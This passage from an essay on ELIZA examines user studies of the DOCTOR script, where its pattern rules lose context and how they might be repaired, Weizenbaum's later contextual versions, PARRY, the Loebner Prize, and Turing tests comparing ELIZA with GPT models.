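With ELIZA, the description made no reliable difference to any rating of the program. Users who heard that it cared reported more frustration than those who heard that it was manipulative. The kind description may have made the replies more disappointing, but the researchers compared about twenty ratings, so the difference in frustration could also be chance.

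One reason for the contrast is that GPT-3 responds to the user's tone. Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that people who think an AI cares treat it more warmly, and that it becomes warmer in return. ELIZA can repeat a kind word, but its script cannot become friendlier over a conversation. ELIZA's ratings were also so low that a bad description could hardly lower them.

The result counts against the idea that a good introduction is enough to make ELIZA convincing, at least today. It is weaker evidence about 1966, because these users knew they were judging an AI, had probably used better ones, and were not told that a person was typing. Half an hour is also long enough to exhaust many of DOCTOR's templates.

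The experiment doesn't seem to have been repeated directly, but *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar one without a conversation. The researchers assigned 470 American adults to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. Everyone then rated the extent to which such models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. The companion video raised the average rating from 2.4 to about 2.8 on a seven-point scale. The researchers found the effect again nine months later with 604 new participants.

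Weizenbaum began his 1966 paper with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away", and he expected that once people understood a program's workings, "its magic crumbles away". The machine video explained that a language model produces text by predicting the next word, yet people who saw it credited the models with about as much mental capacity as people who saw no video. In the second study, however, its viewers relied less on a model's answers when those answers were inconsistent. Weizenbaum could still have been right about ELIZA, because a short video about a huge model isn't a full explanation of a small program.

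### Were users just playing along?

Users may have knowingly played along with ELIZA, though all four explanations assume they really believed it understood them. Weizenbaum told first-time users to play the part of a patient, and Turkle's users helped the program along while knowing what it was.

People's words alone can't settle this. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, points out that the same sentence calling a chatbot conscious can express pretence, ordinary belief or delusion. Personal disclosures are also ambiguous. In the 2023 experiment, some participants told the program about their mental health because they wanted to talk about it, and others did so to test the program.

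People's behavior after the conversation is better evidence of whether they were pretending. The vice president woke a colleague to complain, which nobody does while knowingly playing along. Garfinkel's students were "intensely chagrined" when they learned how the counselor had chosen his answers, so they hadn't been pretending either. In both cases, however, people were wrong about whether a human was there. The objection that users were only pretending is much stronger for those who knew that ELIZA was a program. The secretary's request for privacy and Turkle's observations are consistent with either pretence or belief.

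The 2023 ratings give the objection some further support. Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked users for a judgment rather than a performance, and ELIZA scored close to the lowest possible for seeming human. Even the users who decided for themselves that it had caring motives gave it only 1.5 on this measure, although they rated its empathy at 3.4. They apparently found some sympathy in a program they were certain wasn't a person.

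Today's users credit chatbots with minds without being asked to play a game. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* also cites a 2024 survey by Colombatto and Fleming, in which most participants thought there was at least some chance that ChatGPT was conscious. Frequent users thought it more likely, whereas one would expect the reverse if familiarity weakened the impression, but people who already saw a mind in ChatGPT may simply have used it more. Thinking there is some chance is also much weaker than believing, and the averages of 2.4 to 2.8 in Chen and colleagues' study are low. To test whether the game mattered with ELIZA, a researcher could give only half of the users Weizenbaum's instruction to play a patient, then ask everyone what they thought the program had understood.

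## Where does ELIZA lose the context, and could more rules repair it?

ELIZA loses the context for several reasons. A script writer could fix some of them with a new rule, and a programmer could fix another by changing a few lines of ELIZA's program. The hardest to fix is that ELIZA keeps almost nothing of what the user says. The table gives an example of each, worked through by hand with the 1966 script and a new conversation for each row.

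| Cause | Input | Reply | Where a repair would go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | I am not unhappy. | I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE UNHAPPY | script |
| Words with two senses | My father is a man I like. | IN WHAT WAY | script |
| Swapped pronouns | My boss knows you. | YOUR BOSS KNOWS I | script, in part |
| Discarded text | I am glad you asked. My sister died on Friday. | HOW HAVE I HELPED YOU TO BE GLAD | program |
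| No record | I am not married. (Later) My wife left in May. | IS IT BECAUSE YOU ARE NOT MARRIED THAT YOU CAME TO ME (Later) TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY | program |

Readers can check these replies in the browser version from ELIZA Archaeology. Its `*load` command accepts an altered script, so they can also test the repairs below.

### Negation

ELIZA turns "I am not unhappy" into YOU ARE NOT UNHAPPY and tries the pattern (0 YOU ARE 0 (*SAD UNHAPPY DEPRESSED SICK) 0). The second 0 accepts NOT, and no pattern in DOCTOR contains that word. A script writer could put this rule above the existing one:

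```
((0 YOU ARE NOT (*SAD UNHAPPY DEPRESSED SICK) 0)
 (WHAT MAKES YOU SAY YOU ARE NOT 5))
```

"I am not unhappy" would then get WHAT MAKES YOU SAY YOU ARE NOT UNHAPPY. So would "I'm not unhappy", which reaches the same rules through PRE. But "I am not at all unhappy" would still get a sympathetic reply, because two words separate "not" from "unhappy".

The obvious fix is to add a 0 after NOT (and change the 5 to a 6), but the rule would then also match "I am not sure why I am so unhappy", and ELIZA would ask this user, too, what made them say they were not unhappy. The published script answers that sentence correctly because it ignores "not".

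A sentence can also be negative without the word "not". "The doctor denies that I am sick" gets the reply I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE SICK. A script writer could add patterns for "denies" and "never". Each would help with some sentences, but there would always be more to add. ELIZA's patterns test which words occur and in what order, but the meaning depends on which part of the sentence the negative word applies to.

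Since ELIZA is Turing complete, a script could in principle contain a grammar of English and use it to work this out. Such a script would be extremely laborious to write, and Weizenbaum doubted that it would help. In his 1967 paper he argued that people in conversation type fragments, which may be incomplete or ungrammatical, so a method that depends on analyzing well-formed sentences wouldn't work well. He thought he had to rely on "heuristics and other such impure devices".

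### Words with two senses

"My father is a man I like" has IS before LIKE, so ELIZA takes it for a comparison and asks IN WHAT WAY. This rule would help if it came first in the entry for LIKE:

```
((0 YOU LIKE 0) (NEWKEY))
```

ELIZA would then treat "like" in "I like" as a verb, drop the keyword and go on to MY, which gives TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY. But the scan changes both "I" and "me" to YOU, so "She was to me like a sister" also contains YOU LIKE by the time ELIZA tests it. The published script sensibly replies IN WHAT WAY to that sentence. With the new rule, ELIZA would drop LIKE, find nothing suitable under WAS, and say I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY.

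DOCTOR has many mistakes of this kind:

| Input | Reply |
| --- | --- |
| My washing machine leaks. | DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU |
| I am better at chess than he is. | HOW HAVE I HELPED YOU TO BE BETTER |
| I am sick of work. | I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE SICK |
| No trains ran today. | ARE YOU SAYING 'NO' JUST TO BE NEGATIVE |

A script writer could prevent each of these mistakes with a more specific pattern, but someone has to notice the mistake first and then check that the new pattern doesn't spoil another reply. The more general approach is to give the program information about what words mean. Weizenbaum mentioned M. R. Quillian, whose system searched a dictionary of meanings. It could interpret "works for" as "is employed by" in "John works for Harry" but as "is applicable to" when the subject is an algorithm. ELIZA's script has nothing comparable, apart from tags such as FAMILY.

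### Pronouns

In English, "you" can be a subject or an object, but "I" changes to "me" as an object. ELIZA always replaces YOU with I, even where the sentence needs "me". Many of DOCTOR's templates avoid this error by supplying their own pronouns, but those that copy the end of a sentence can't, so "My boss knows you" becomes YOUR BOSS KNOWS I.

A rule under MY could correct this particular sentence:

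```
((0 YOUR 0 I) (PRE (1 2 3 ME) (=MY)))
```

If the text ends in I, the rule changes it to ME and restarts from the top of the entry. The reply is then YOUR BOSS KNOWS ME. This change would be safe in most sentences, because English sentences seldom end with a subject.

Choosing between I and ME is harder in the middle of a sentence. "My boss knows you well" should become YOUR BOSS KNOWS ME WELL, but "My boss knows you lie" should become YOUR BOSS KNOWS I LIE. The words before the pronoun are identical, so the rule would have to detect that "lie" is a verb with "you" as its subject. A script could list verbs, but the list would have to be enormous, and "lie" is also a noun.

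Other grammatical errors in the replies result from keeping the script short. DOCTOR replaces WERE with WAS so that one set of patterns can handle both, and it therefore answers "My shoes were wet" with YOUR SHOES WAS WET. Weizenbaum could have avoided this by keeping WERE and listing both words in the patterns.

### Discarded text

The reply to the user whose sister died is probably the worst in the first table, and no rule in a script can prevent it. ELIZA finds keywords in "I am glad you asked", so it stops reading at the period and deletes the rest, including the mention of the sister, before it tries any patterns. Leaving out the period would get a better reply, because ELIZA would then read to the end, find MY, which outranks the other keywords, and reply TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY.

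A programmer could fix this fault in the program with a few more lines of code and a little more memory, by making ELIZA read all the phrases and keep the one with the highest-ranked keyword. ELIZA would still work on a single phrase, so it could not use one sentence to interpret another. Keeping the whole input would create a different problem, because a 0 in a pattern would match across sentences and the templates would copy far too much.

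### No record of the conversation

The example of the unmarried man comes from Weizenbaum's 1966 paper. He wrote that if a user says he isn't married and later speaks of his wife, a better ELIZA should tentatively infer that he is a widower or divorced, though the man might simply be confused. The existing ELIZA can't make this inference because it hasn't kept the first remark. Its MEMORY rule stores a reworded copy of "My wife left in May" because that sentence contains "my", but it stores nothing from "I am not married".

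Storing both remarks wouldn't have helped, because ELIZA can only print a stored remark and can't compare it with anything. Shrager points out that a conversation looks like a list of sentences, but speakers connect its parts, sometimes explicitly with phrases such as "before you said". DOCTOR's template EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR 3 imitates such a connection, but the user has to work out how the old remark relates to the present subject.

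ELIZA builds a new keystack for every input, so the stack can direct it to another word in the same sentence but never to a word in an earlier sentence. Berry and colleagues are therefore too generous when they credit the 1966 version with "sophisticated contextual memory" because of NEWKEY and the keystack.

The one loophole is that ELIZA stores which template of each pattern it used last, and a script could use this to record a fact. A pattern with two templates would work as a switch, with one position meaning that the user has said he is unmarried and the other that he hasn't. When he mentioned a wife, a rule could use the pattern to find out its position. This would also move the switch, so the script would have to use the pattern again to move it back, but PRE and links make this possible. With enough effort, a script writer could therefore make ELIZA question the unmarried man about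 his wife under the published rules.

DOCTOR doesn't do this, and the technique would be of limited use because the script's writer would have to foresee every fact and build a switch for it. ELIZA could record that a user had a wife, but not that her name was Griselda, unless the script already contained that name. It can keep an unfamiliar word only inside a MEMORY remark, which it can't consult when it answers something else.

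### Keeping a conversation going

ELIZA's failure to account for the wife is less conspicuous than the grammatical error in YOUR BOSS KNOWS I, but it matters more. TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY is grammatical and suits the user's last sentence, so it succeeds if the aim is only to keep him typing. Weizenbaum rejected that standard in the 1966 paper, writing that the crucial test of understanding, "as every teacher should know", is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what he is told, not whether he can continue a conversation.

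Weizenbaum drew DOCTOR's apparent conclusions himself when he wrote its rules. If a user types "Everybody hates me", the program sooner or later asks whether they can think of anyone in particular, a question based on a reasonable inference about people who say "everybody". Weizenbaum acknowledged that such rules rest on specific hypotheses about the world, and that the script is loosely a model of part of it. But ELIZA applies the rule to every sentence with that keyword, including "Everybody has a birthday", which gets REALLY, EVERYBODY. Weizenbaum found such failures useful because a script, like any program, shows clearly where its author's understanding of the subject stops.

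Weizenbaum argued that to pass his test, a program must at least be able to store selected parts of its input. Storage alone isn't enough, because most of the difficulty is in choosing what to store. He therefore thought that the program itself, not any particular script, limited how far ELIZA's "understanding" could be extended.

The program would also have to stop hiding its mistakes, because a user who doesn't know that it has missed something has no reason to give the explanation that could correct it. Weizenbaum wrote that one of ELIZA's principal objectives until then had been to conceal that it didn't understand. Most of the stock remarks do this, and so do replies such as I SEE. A script could easily reveal a failure by replacing PLEASE GO ON with a statement that the program had recognized none of the user's words. But the program would also need somewhere to store the user's explanation,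 or it would miss the same thing the next time.

Successive drafts of DOCTOR show that Weizenbaum repaired some replies by making ELIZA use less of the user's sentence. In the earliest surviving draft, the last pattern under WHY put the rest of the user's question after WHY DO YOU THINK, so "Why is he so cold" would have got the ungrammatical reply WHY DO YOU THINK IS HE SO COLD. In the next draft he replaced this pattern with a link to WHAT, and the reply became WHY DO YOU ASK. Hay (2024) says the drafts suggest that Weizenbaum got better at hiding ELIZA's ignorance one small change at a time, "almost as if it was built without a plan."

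Weizenbaum planned a future program that would detect contradictions in its user's beliefs. He expected that conversations with it "would often turn into arguments", which a Rogerian therapist would try to avoid.

### What Weizenbaum meant by context

The 1967 paper "Contextual Understanding by Computers" begins with the question of what it would mean for a machine to understand. Weizenbaum thought nobody understands another person completely, because that would require sharing the other's entire life experience. But people do understand one another "to within acceptable tolerances", and what is acceptable depends on the purpose of the conversation. He thought it unfair to ask more of a machine. This differs greatly from his position in 1976, when he insisted that a therapist must share in the patient's experience, though he could have replied that therapy requires unusually strict tolerances.

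Weizenbaum distinguished two levels of context. The global context is the general situation, such as an interview with a psychiatrist, and it gives each remark a rough meaning. Strangers usually have to find a global context before their conversation flows. Within that context, speakers set up subcontexts, and others inside those, which he pictured as the branches of a tree. At a cocktail party, people move from one subject to the next and rarely return, so the tree is nearly a straight line. Two physicists discussing an experiment keep returning to earlier points and branching off again. They know they have succeeded when they are back to talking about what they set out to discuss.

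On this account, the DOCTOR script supplies a global context but no narrower ones. Weizenbaum told readers who found the "Men are all alike" conversation smooth that they had supplied the continuity themselves, since each reply responds only to the input just before it. He made an exception for the last reply, about the boyfriend, but even that is doubtful because ELIZA chose it without regard to the subject.

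Weizenbaum then described how to add subcontexts. Suppose the user says that a family member drinks, and a pattern matches the sentence. The match identifies the subject and suggests what the user is likely to say next, so the program should prepare for that. Weizenbaum attached extra rules to some patterns, which the program would use only if a suitable subcontext already existed. He left out the details but printed six inputs from a version of DOCTOR that had these rules. The table compares that version's replies with those the 1966 script would give if the same inputs opened a conversation.

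| Input | 1966 script | DOCTOR with subcontexts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Because you are so stubborn. | IS THAT THE REAL REASON | IS THAT THE REAL REASON |
| Maybe. | YOU DON'T SEEM QUITE CERTAIN | WHAT IS A BETTER REASON THEN |
| My stomach hurts. | YOUR STOMACH HURTS | TELL ME ABOUT YOUR PAINS IN GENERAL |
| My head bothers me, too. | WHY DO YOU SAY YOUR HEAD BOTHERS YOU | YOU SEE SOME PSYCHOLOGICAL REASON WHY YOUR HEAD SHOULD PAIN YOU |
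| Maybe. | WHY THE UNCERTAIN TONE | YOU THINK COMING HERE MIGHT HELP ALLEVIATE YOUR HEAD PAIN |
| Certainly. | YOU SEEM QUITE POSITIVE | LET'S TALK ABOUT YOUR FEELINGS WHEN YOU THINK OF YOUR HEAD … |

The 1966 script responds to the words "maybe" and "certainly" themselves, because ELIZA has no record of having asked anything. The later version treats them as answers. It interprets the first "maybe" as no, since the user is admitting that the reason wasn't the real one, and the second as yes. It also keeps the headache as the subject when the user types only "Certainly", which doesn't mention it.

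Weizenbaum's sample is short and he chose it himself, so it doesn't show how often the new rules were right. A user who said "maybe" because they doubted the first reason would have found WHAT IS A BETTER REASON THEN a little pushy. The script's writer must still anticipate the subcontexts and decide what "maybe" means in each.

### The new ELIZA

By 1967 Weizenbaum had replaced the original program with another, also called ELIZA, that could hold three scripts at once and fetch others from a disk. One script could act as a hospital receptionist, find out what was wrong and transfer the patient to a specialist's script, which could send him back with an explanation. The word "tone" could then mean muscle tone in one script and a sound in another. A single large script could have done the same, but Weizenbaum thought it would be extremely hard to maintain. He also hoped that specialists would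 find time to write short scripts about their own fields.

The other main addition was an evaluator, which could carry out calculations of any complexity and store the results. In one conversation, the user told the new ELIZA that the area of a sphere is pi times its diameter squared and that the diameter of an object is twice its radius. The user then typed that the radius of a ball was 10 and asked for its area.

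ELIZA had no definition of a ball. It asked whether to assume that a ball was a circle, presumably because the rule for a circle's area also used a radius. The user said no. ELIZA then suggested that a ball was a sphere and an object, the user agreed, and it gave the area as 1256.6359. When the user next asked for the ball's diameter, ELIZA answered 20 without another question because it had stored the information.

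Later the user told ELIZA the radius of a globe and added that a globe is a sphere and a sphere is an object. This time ELIZA had everything it needed and gave the area at once, combining the radius with those two statements and two rules of geometry. It drew a valid conclusion from what the user had told it, so within this tiny subject it passed the test from the 1966 paper.

ELIZA's question about the ball had also shown exactly what information was missing. Toward the end, the user defined some German phrases and then asked in German for the square of *x*, but typed "is" instead of the "ist" he had taught it. ELIZA replied that it didn't understand. He corrected the word and got the answer, 900. DOCTOR has no keyword for such a sentence, so it would usually have given the next of its four stock remarks. I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY would at least have indicated a problem, but PLEASE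 GO ON would have given the user no reason to look for a mistake.

The program still depended on the user for its facts. If he had confirmed that the ball was a circle, the program would presumably have given it the area of a flat disk and stored it as a circle from then on, because it had no other knowledge of balls to check his answer against.

A second conversation used a teaching script by Edwin Taylor of MIT's Education Research Center. ELIZA asked a student how to synchronize a clock in New York with one in San Francisco. The student proposed carrying a watch between the cities, and ELIZA checked that the watch would travel much more slowly than light. It then invited him to try another method, and he proposed sending light signals in both directions from St. Louis. When he said that the two signals would leave at the same time, ELIZA typed AHA, I'VE GOT YOU and asked how he could assume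 a "same time" before he had synchronized anything. He correctly answered that the signals left from the same point.

Weizenbaum concluded that these programs had "understood what they were being told". His reason was that people feel understood when their partner asks relevant questions and finally answers theirs or solves their problem. Relevant questions are weak evidence, because DOCTOR's users may have felt understood too. Answering a question or solving a problem is harder to do by accident, and the geometry conversation meets that test. The clock conversation may have been an excellent lesson, but it is less convincing evidence of understanding. ELIZA asked mostly narrow questions with a few likely answers, so Taylor could have worked out most of the discussion in advance, as Weizenbaum had done with "everybody".

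### What remained beyond it

The new ELIZA managed these conversations by accepting only a narrow range of input. The geometry script had only about a dozen keywords that led to patterns, including "what", "call", "let" and "define". Weizenbaum pointed out that the sentence "Let me try to define what the call of the sea means" contains five of them, but that the program would reply that it didn't understand. He thought DOCTOR could perhaps understand it. The published DOCTOR script would find the keyword WHAT and reply WHY DO YOU ASK, although the user hasn't asked anything.

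Weizenbaum concluded that, in practice, a program could recognize language usefully if given even a fairly broad context, but that a program that understood language in general was "for the present beyond our means". Besides Quillian, he mentioned two others working on parts of the problem. Bobrow's STUDENT could recognize an ambiguity in an algebra problem and sometimes ask about it, and Bertram Raphael's program SIR specialized in storing relations such as "a ball is a sphere" and reasoning from them.

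Scripts became more powerful after that. *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* reports that the version in Hayward's 1968 manual seems to have built an interpreter for MAD-SLIP, the language of the original program, into its scripts. A script writer could then have used an ordinary instruction to record that a user was unmarried, and checked the record whenever that user mentioned a wife. The 1967 paper contains no conversation in which ELIZA catches a user in a contradiction, and nobody can test whether the later versions could have caught one, because their code is missing.

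## How have later chatbots scored against ELIZA?

Researchers still include ELIZA in experiments, usually as a baseline they expect newer chatbots to beat. In Turing tests run since 2023, judges took it for a person in about a fifth of conversations, and some modern language models did no better. In therapy trials, newer chatbots have had more difficulty outperforming it. Tests of the first chatbots after ELIZA included no weak program for comparison, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

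### PARRY, the paranoid patient

In the early 1970s, Colby, the Stanford psychiatrist who wanted computers to treat patients, and his group wrote PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Its character was a man who bet on horses, had fought with a bookmaker and believed the Mafia was after him. PARRY looked for familiar words and phrases in the interviewer's questions, much as ELIZA does, and answered mostly with sentences the group had written in advance.

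PARRY's main addition was an emotional state, made up of numbers for fear, anger and mistrust. An insult raised anger, and a question that approached the subject of the Mafia raised fear. The numbers gradually fell if the interviewer stayed friendly. They helped determine the next reply, so PARRY might answer a question politely early in an interview but refuse to answer it after an insult. DOCTOR has nothing comparable. Shrager (2026), in *PARRY Parries Again*, reports that a 1974 copy of PARRY is running again. At startup, the user can choose a weak, mild or strong version and watch the emotion variables change.

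Colby, Franklin Hilf, Sylvia Weber and Helena Kraemer published a test of PARRY in 1972. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed two patients by teletype, a real one with paranoia and PARRY. They didn't know that a program was involved, and their task was to rate how paranoid the answers were. Colby's group then mailed transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which patient was the computer. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. The group also asked 100 computer scientists, of whom 67 replied and 32 were right. Both groups could have done as well by tossing a coin. (Popular accounts often give the computer scientists' score, 48 percent, to the psychiatrists.)

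*Who are you?* (2026) notes that Colby's group deliberately put PARRY through a version of Turing's test, whereas other people treated ELIZA as a candidate for the test and Weizenbaum objected.

But the test was easy for PARRY. The people who had to spot the computer read other people's interviews and couldn't ask their own questions, and the psychiatrists who did the interviewing had no reason to try to catch a machine. Paranoia is also an even better cover for a program's failures than Rogerian therapy. When a paranoid patient evades a question or abruptly changes the subject, a psychiatrist will put it down to the illness. Weizenbaum made this point with a cruel joke in a 1974 letter to *Communications of the ACM*, announcing that he had perfectly simulated an autistic child with a program that never replied.

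Testing the judges on a program that talked nonsense would have answered part of this objection. If they also failed to distinguish that program from a patient, their failure with PARRY would mean very little. Colby and Hilf later built such a program, RANDOM-PARRY, which picked its replies at random from PARRY's stock, much as Garfinkel's student counselor read out random answers.

### PARRY meets DOCTOR

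PARRY's most famous interview was with a copy of DOCTOR, on September 18, 1972. Cerf (1973) printed the whole session "for your entertainment" in *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR*. PARRY ran at Stanford and DOCTOR at Bolt Beranek and Newman, and people at UCLA connected to both over the ARPANET. According to Shrager, this DOCTOR descended from Cosell's Lisp version.

Colby gave PARRY a story designed to lead an interviewer toward the Mafia by way of horse racing and bookmakers. PARRY brought up the Bay Meadows racetrack, then crooked gambling, then a bookie who hadn't paid. DOCTOR never pursued the story. When PARRY said it had beaten up the bookie and feared revenge from his friends in the underworld, DOCTOR asked, "What else would you like to discuss?" PARRY typed "I went to the races" six times during the session and got a stock remark each time.

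Of DOCTOR's 63 replies, 27 were stock remarks of this kind, drawn from a set of five. Weizenbaum's published conversation has none in fifteen replies, largely because of its subject. His user talked about her parents and her unhappiness, which his script has rules for, while PARRY talked about horses and bookmakers, which DOCTOR had no rules for. The session with PARRY is a better guide to how DOCTOR copes with a subject that its author didn't foresee.

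PARRY complained that DOCTOR kept asking the same things, had a one-track mind and was "a real nag". The complaint was fair, although PARRY had repeated itself too. When PARRY said it would rather not discuss something anymore, DOCTOR asked whether it would like to discuss its nerves, which PARRY had mentioned three remarks earlier. DOCTOR asked for $399.29 at the end of the conversation. Cerf called PARRY the "most persistent and patient paranoid" he had ever met.

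Nobody scored the conversation, so we can't judge from it which program was more convincing. But it shows that two programs can keep up an exchange for 63 turns while each uses little of what the other types. In April 2026 Lane, who had restored Weizenbaum's program, repeated the experiment with the original ELIZA as the therapist, copying each message across by hand.

### The first Loebner Prize

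In November 1991 the businessman Hugh Loebner sponsored a Turing test at the Computer Museum in Boston. He offered a small prize for the most humanlike program and promised a large one for any program that passed. Joseph Weintraub won the small prize with PC Therapist, a program similar to ELIZA. Five of the ten judges thought it was a person. Three judges thought a human expert on Shakespeare was a computer because she knew more than they expected a person to know.

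The organizers restricted each conversation to one topic, which the entrant chose in advance. Weintraub chose "whimsical conversation". Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who helped run the contest, pointed out in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that this is a style, not a topic. If a program is supposed to be whimsical, a reply that has nothing to do with the question looks like part of the fun. Whimsy excused the program's ignorance, as the role of therapist did for ELIZA and paranoia did for PARRY.

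Shieber's larger criticism was that the contest rewarded the wrong work. Turing's test is demanding because the judge can ask about anything, and restricting the topic removes most of the difficulty. No program of the time had any chance in an unrestricted test, so entrants who wanted the annual prize were better off improving their tricks than working on language. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the winner misled judges with one such trick, imitating human typing errors.

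Weintraub won three more times. The contest ran until 2020 without any program winning the large prize. Each year's judges compared only that year's entrants, so without a fixed comparison such as ELIZA, it is hard to say how much the programs improved.

### ELIZA against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, compared ELIZA with later chatbots in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). On a public website, volunteer judges each talked to one partner for up to five minutes without knowing whether it was a person or a program. The judge sent the first message and at the end had to decide whether the partner was human or AI. The programs were ELIZA, in a Python version based on the DOCTOR script, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with many different prompts (written instructions on how to behave). The language models'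 messages arrived after a delay that imitated typing and thinking.

Jones and Bergen analyzed 4,730 games. Judges called real people human in 66 percent of them. The results for some of the programs were:

| Program and prompt | Called human | Games | Called human when it was the judge's first game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, "Dragon" | 50% | 855 | 51% |
| GPT-4, "November" | 31% | 446 | 43% |
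| ELIZA | 22% | 171 | 15% |
| GPT-4, "AI21" | 21% | 43 | 32% |
| GPT-3.5, "November" | 20% | 79 | 26% |
| GPT-3.5, "Dragon" | 14% | 28 | 16% |
| GPT-4, "India" | 6% | 18 | 11% |

ELIZA finished ahead of every version of GPT-3.5 and several of GPT-4. This result got a lot of attention, but the lead over GPT-3.5 is uncertain. ELIZA beat the best GPT-3.5 prompt by two percentage points, and with 171 and 79 games respectively, a gap that small could easily be chance. The website also sent judges more often to the programs that were doing well, so the worst scores are based on few games. If we count only judges' first games, ELIZA falls behind three of the four GPT-3.5 prompts, though those samples are even smaller. We can safely conclude only that ELIZA did about as well as a badly instructed language model.

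Jones and Bergen suggested three reasons why ELIZA did surprisingly well. It lacked the habits that judges had learned to expect from a language model, such as long and helpful answers. Its replies were cautious, so it never gave itself away with a false statement. Some judges said they thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI model.

The published 1966 script shows how the first two reasons work, although the Python version may differ from it in places. These are typical questions from a judge, each at the start of a conversation:

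| Judge's question | Reply by the 1966 script |
| --- | --- |
| Where do you live | WE WERE DISCUSSING YOU - NOT ME |
| How old are you | WHY DO YOU ASK |
| What is 4 times 28 | WHY DO YOU ASK |
| Are you a bot | WHY ARE YOU INTERESTED IN WHETHER I AM A BOT OR NOT |
| Are you a machine | DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU |

No chatbot built to be helpful would answer like this, but a bored or suspicious stranger might. Judges in the same study said they had decided a partner was human partly because it was uncooperative. The vice president who telephoned Bobrow had also taken uncooperative replies to be a person's.

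The third reason is that judges' expectations of computers had changed. In 1966 a reply that missed the point was a sign of a computer. By 2023 judges knew that computers could write well, and some concluded that replies as clumsy as ELIZA's had to come from a person. They weren't crediting ELIZA with understanding, so their verdicts aren't examples of the ELIZA effect in Hofstadter's sense.

### The controlled test of 2024

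The public test had obvious weaknesses. Some of the human partners pretended to be an AI for fun, people could play many times, and Jones and Bergen tried dozens of model and prompt combinations, then reported the best. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they removed most of these problems. They paid 500 people to take part, assigned them to groups at random, let each play only once, and registered the hypotheses in advance. About 100 judges met each kind of partner. Both language models used an adapted version of the Dragon prompt, which told them to be a young, laconic person who spelled poorly and didn't take the game very seriously.

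In the later test, judges called ELIZA human in 22 percent of games, GPT-3.5 in 50 percent, GPT-4 in 54 percent and real people in 67 percent. ELIZA's score was unchanged from 2023, but GPT-3.5's had more than tripled from the 14 percent it got with the earlier Dragon prompt, although that figure came from only 28 games. The later test also had different judges and may have used a newer version of the model, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Still, the increase suggests that the 2023 result was a poor measure of what GPT-3.5 could do.

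Jones and Bergen included ELIZA in this experiment to check that the judges were paying attention. They wanted to show that judges couldn't distinguish GPT-4 from a person, in which case its score should be near 50 percent. But inattentive judges answering at random would also produce a score near 50 percent. Jones and Bergen therefore decided beforehand that GPT-4 would pass only if its score was statistically indistinguishable from 50 percent and ELIZA's was clearly below 50 percent. Psychologists call the second condition a manipulation check.

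ELIZA's true score was plausibly between 15 and 31 percent, well below the 50 percent expected by chance. GPT-4's was plausibly between 44 and 63 percent, a range that includes chance. Testing a weak program like ELIZA helps show whether players are careful enough to catch an obvious bot. An earlier online game by Jannai and colleagues lacked this check. Its players had only two minutes and correctly identified bots 60 percent of the time, but their mistakes could have come from good bots or from careless players.

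The judges also gave different reasons for identifying ELIZA and the GPT models as AI. For ELIZA, they mostly mentioned unnatural responses and a lack of awareness of the context. One wrote that it "did not put forth any effort to convince me". For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, they more often mentioned a forced persona, excessive informality or a lack of personality, and they gave the same reasons when they wrongly called a human an AI.

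Whether GPT-4 "passed" depends on the standard. It matched the 50 percent expected from guessing, but real people did significantly better. The abstract of the version published later under the same title accordingly adds the words "on some interpretations".

### Choosing between ELIZA and a person

In both of these tests the judge talked to one partner at a time. Turing had described a judge who questions both a human and a machine and has to say which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025) used this arrangement in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The data came from 284 people, 126 of them students at their university and the rest paid participants recruited online. Each played eight five-minute rounds, as judge or as human partner, and the judges saw both conversations on a split screen.

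Across 1,023 games, judges chose ELIZA over the real person 23 percent of the time. They chose GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-4, 21 percent of the time, so ELIZA again scored about the same as a language model. GPT-4o had no persona. Jones and Bergen tested the other two models, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with and without one. The persona raised GPT-4.5's score from 36 to 73 percent and LLaMa's from 38 to 56 percent.

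The 23 percent measures something different from the 22 percent in the earlier tests. Judges in those tests had one partner at a time and were free to call every partner an AI. The 23 percent comes from judges who had two partners and had to pick one as the human, so a judge who couldn't decide would pick ELIZA half the time. If judges chose ELIZA only when they were guessing, they must have guessed in 46 percent of the games. Some probably did have positive reasons for choosing ELIZA, in which case they guessed less often. Either way, the figure doesn't mean that ELIZA's conversation convinced 23 percent of people.

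Jones and Bergen (2026) published the study in a journal in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, along with a replication in which judges had fifteen minutes. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports the replication's results. With 205 new participants, judges picked GPT-5 over the real person 59 percent of the time, LLaMa 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. LLaMa's score was the same as in the shorter test. ELIZA's fell from 23 percent, as one would expect once its templates start to repeat, although the drop might also be chance.

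Here are the four tests together:

| | Partners | Time limit | ELIZA | Language models without a persona | Language models with a persona | Real people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023, public | one | 5 min | 22% | not comparable | 5–50%, depending on model and prompt | 66% |
| 2024, controlled | one | 5 min | 22% | not tested | GPT-3.5 50%, GPT-4 54% | 67% |
| 2025 | two | 5 min | 23% | GPT-4o 21%, GPT-4.5 36%, LLaMa 38% | GPT-4.5 73%, LLaMa 56% | the remainder in each case |
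| 2026 replication | two | 15 min | 17% | not tested | GPT-5 59%, LLaMa 56% | the remainder in each case |

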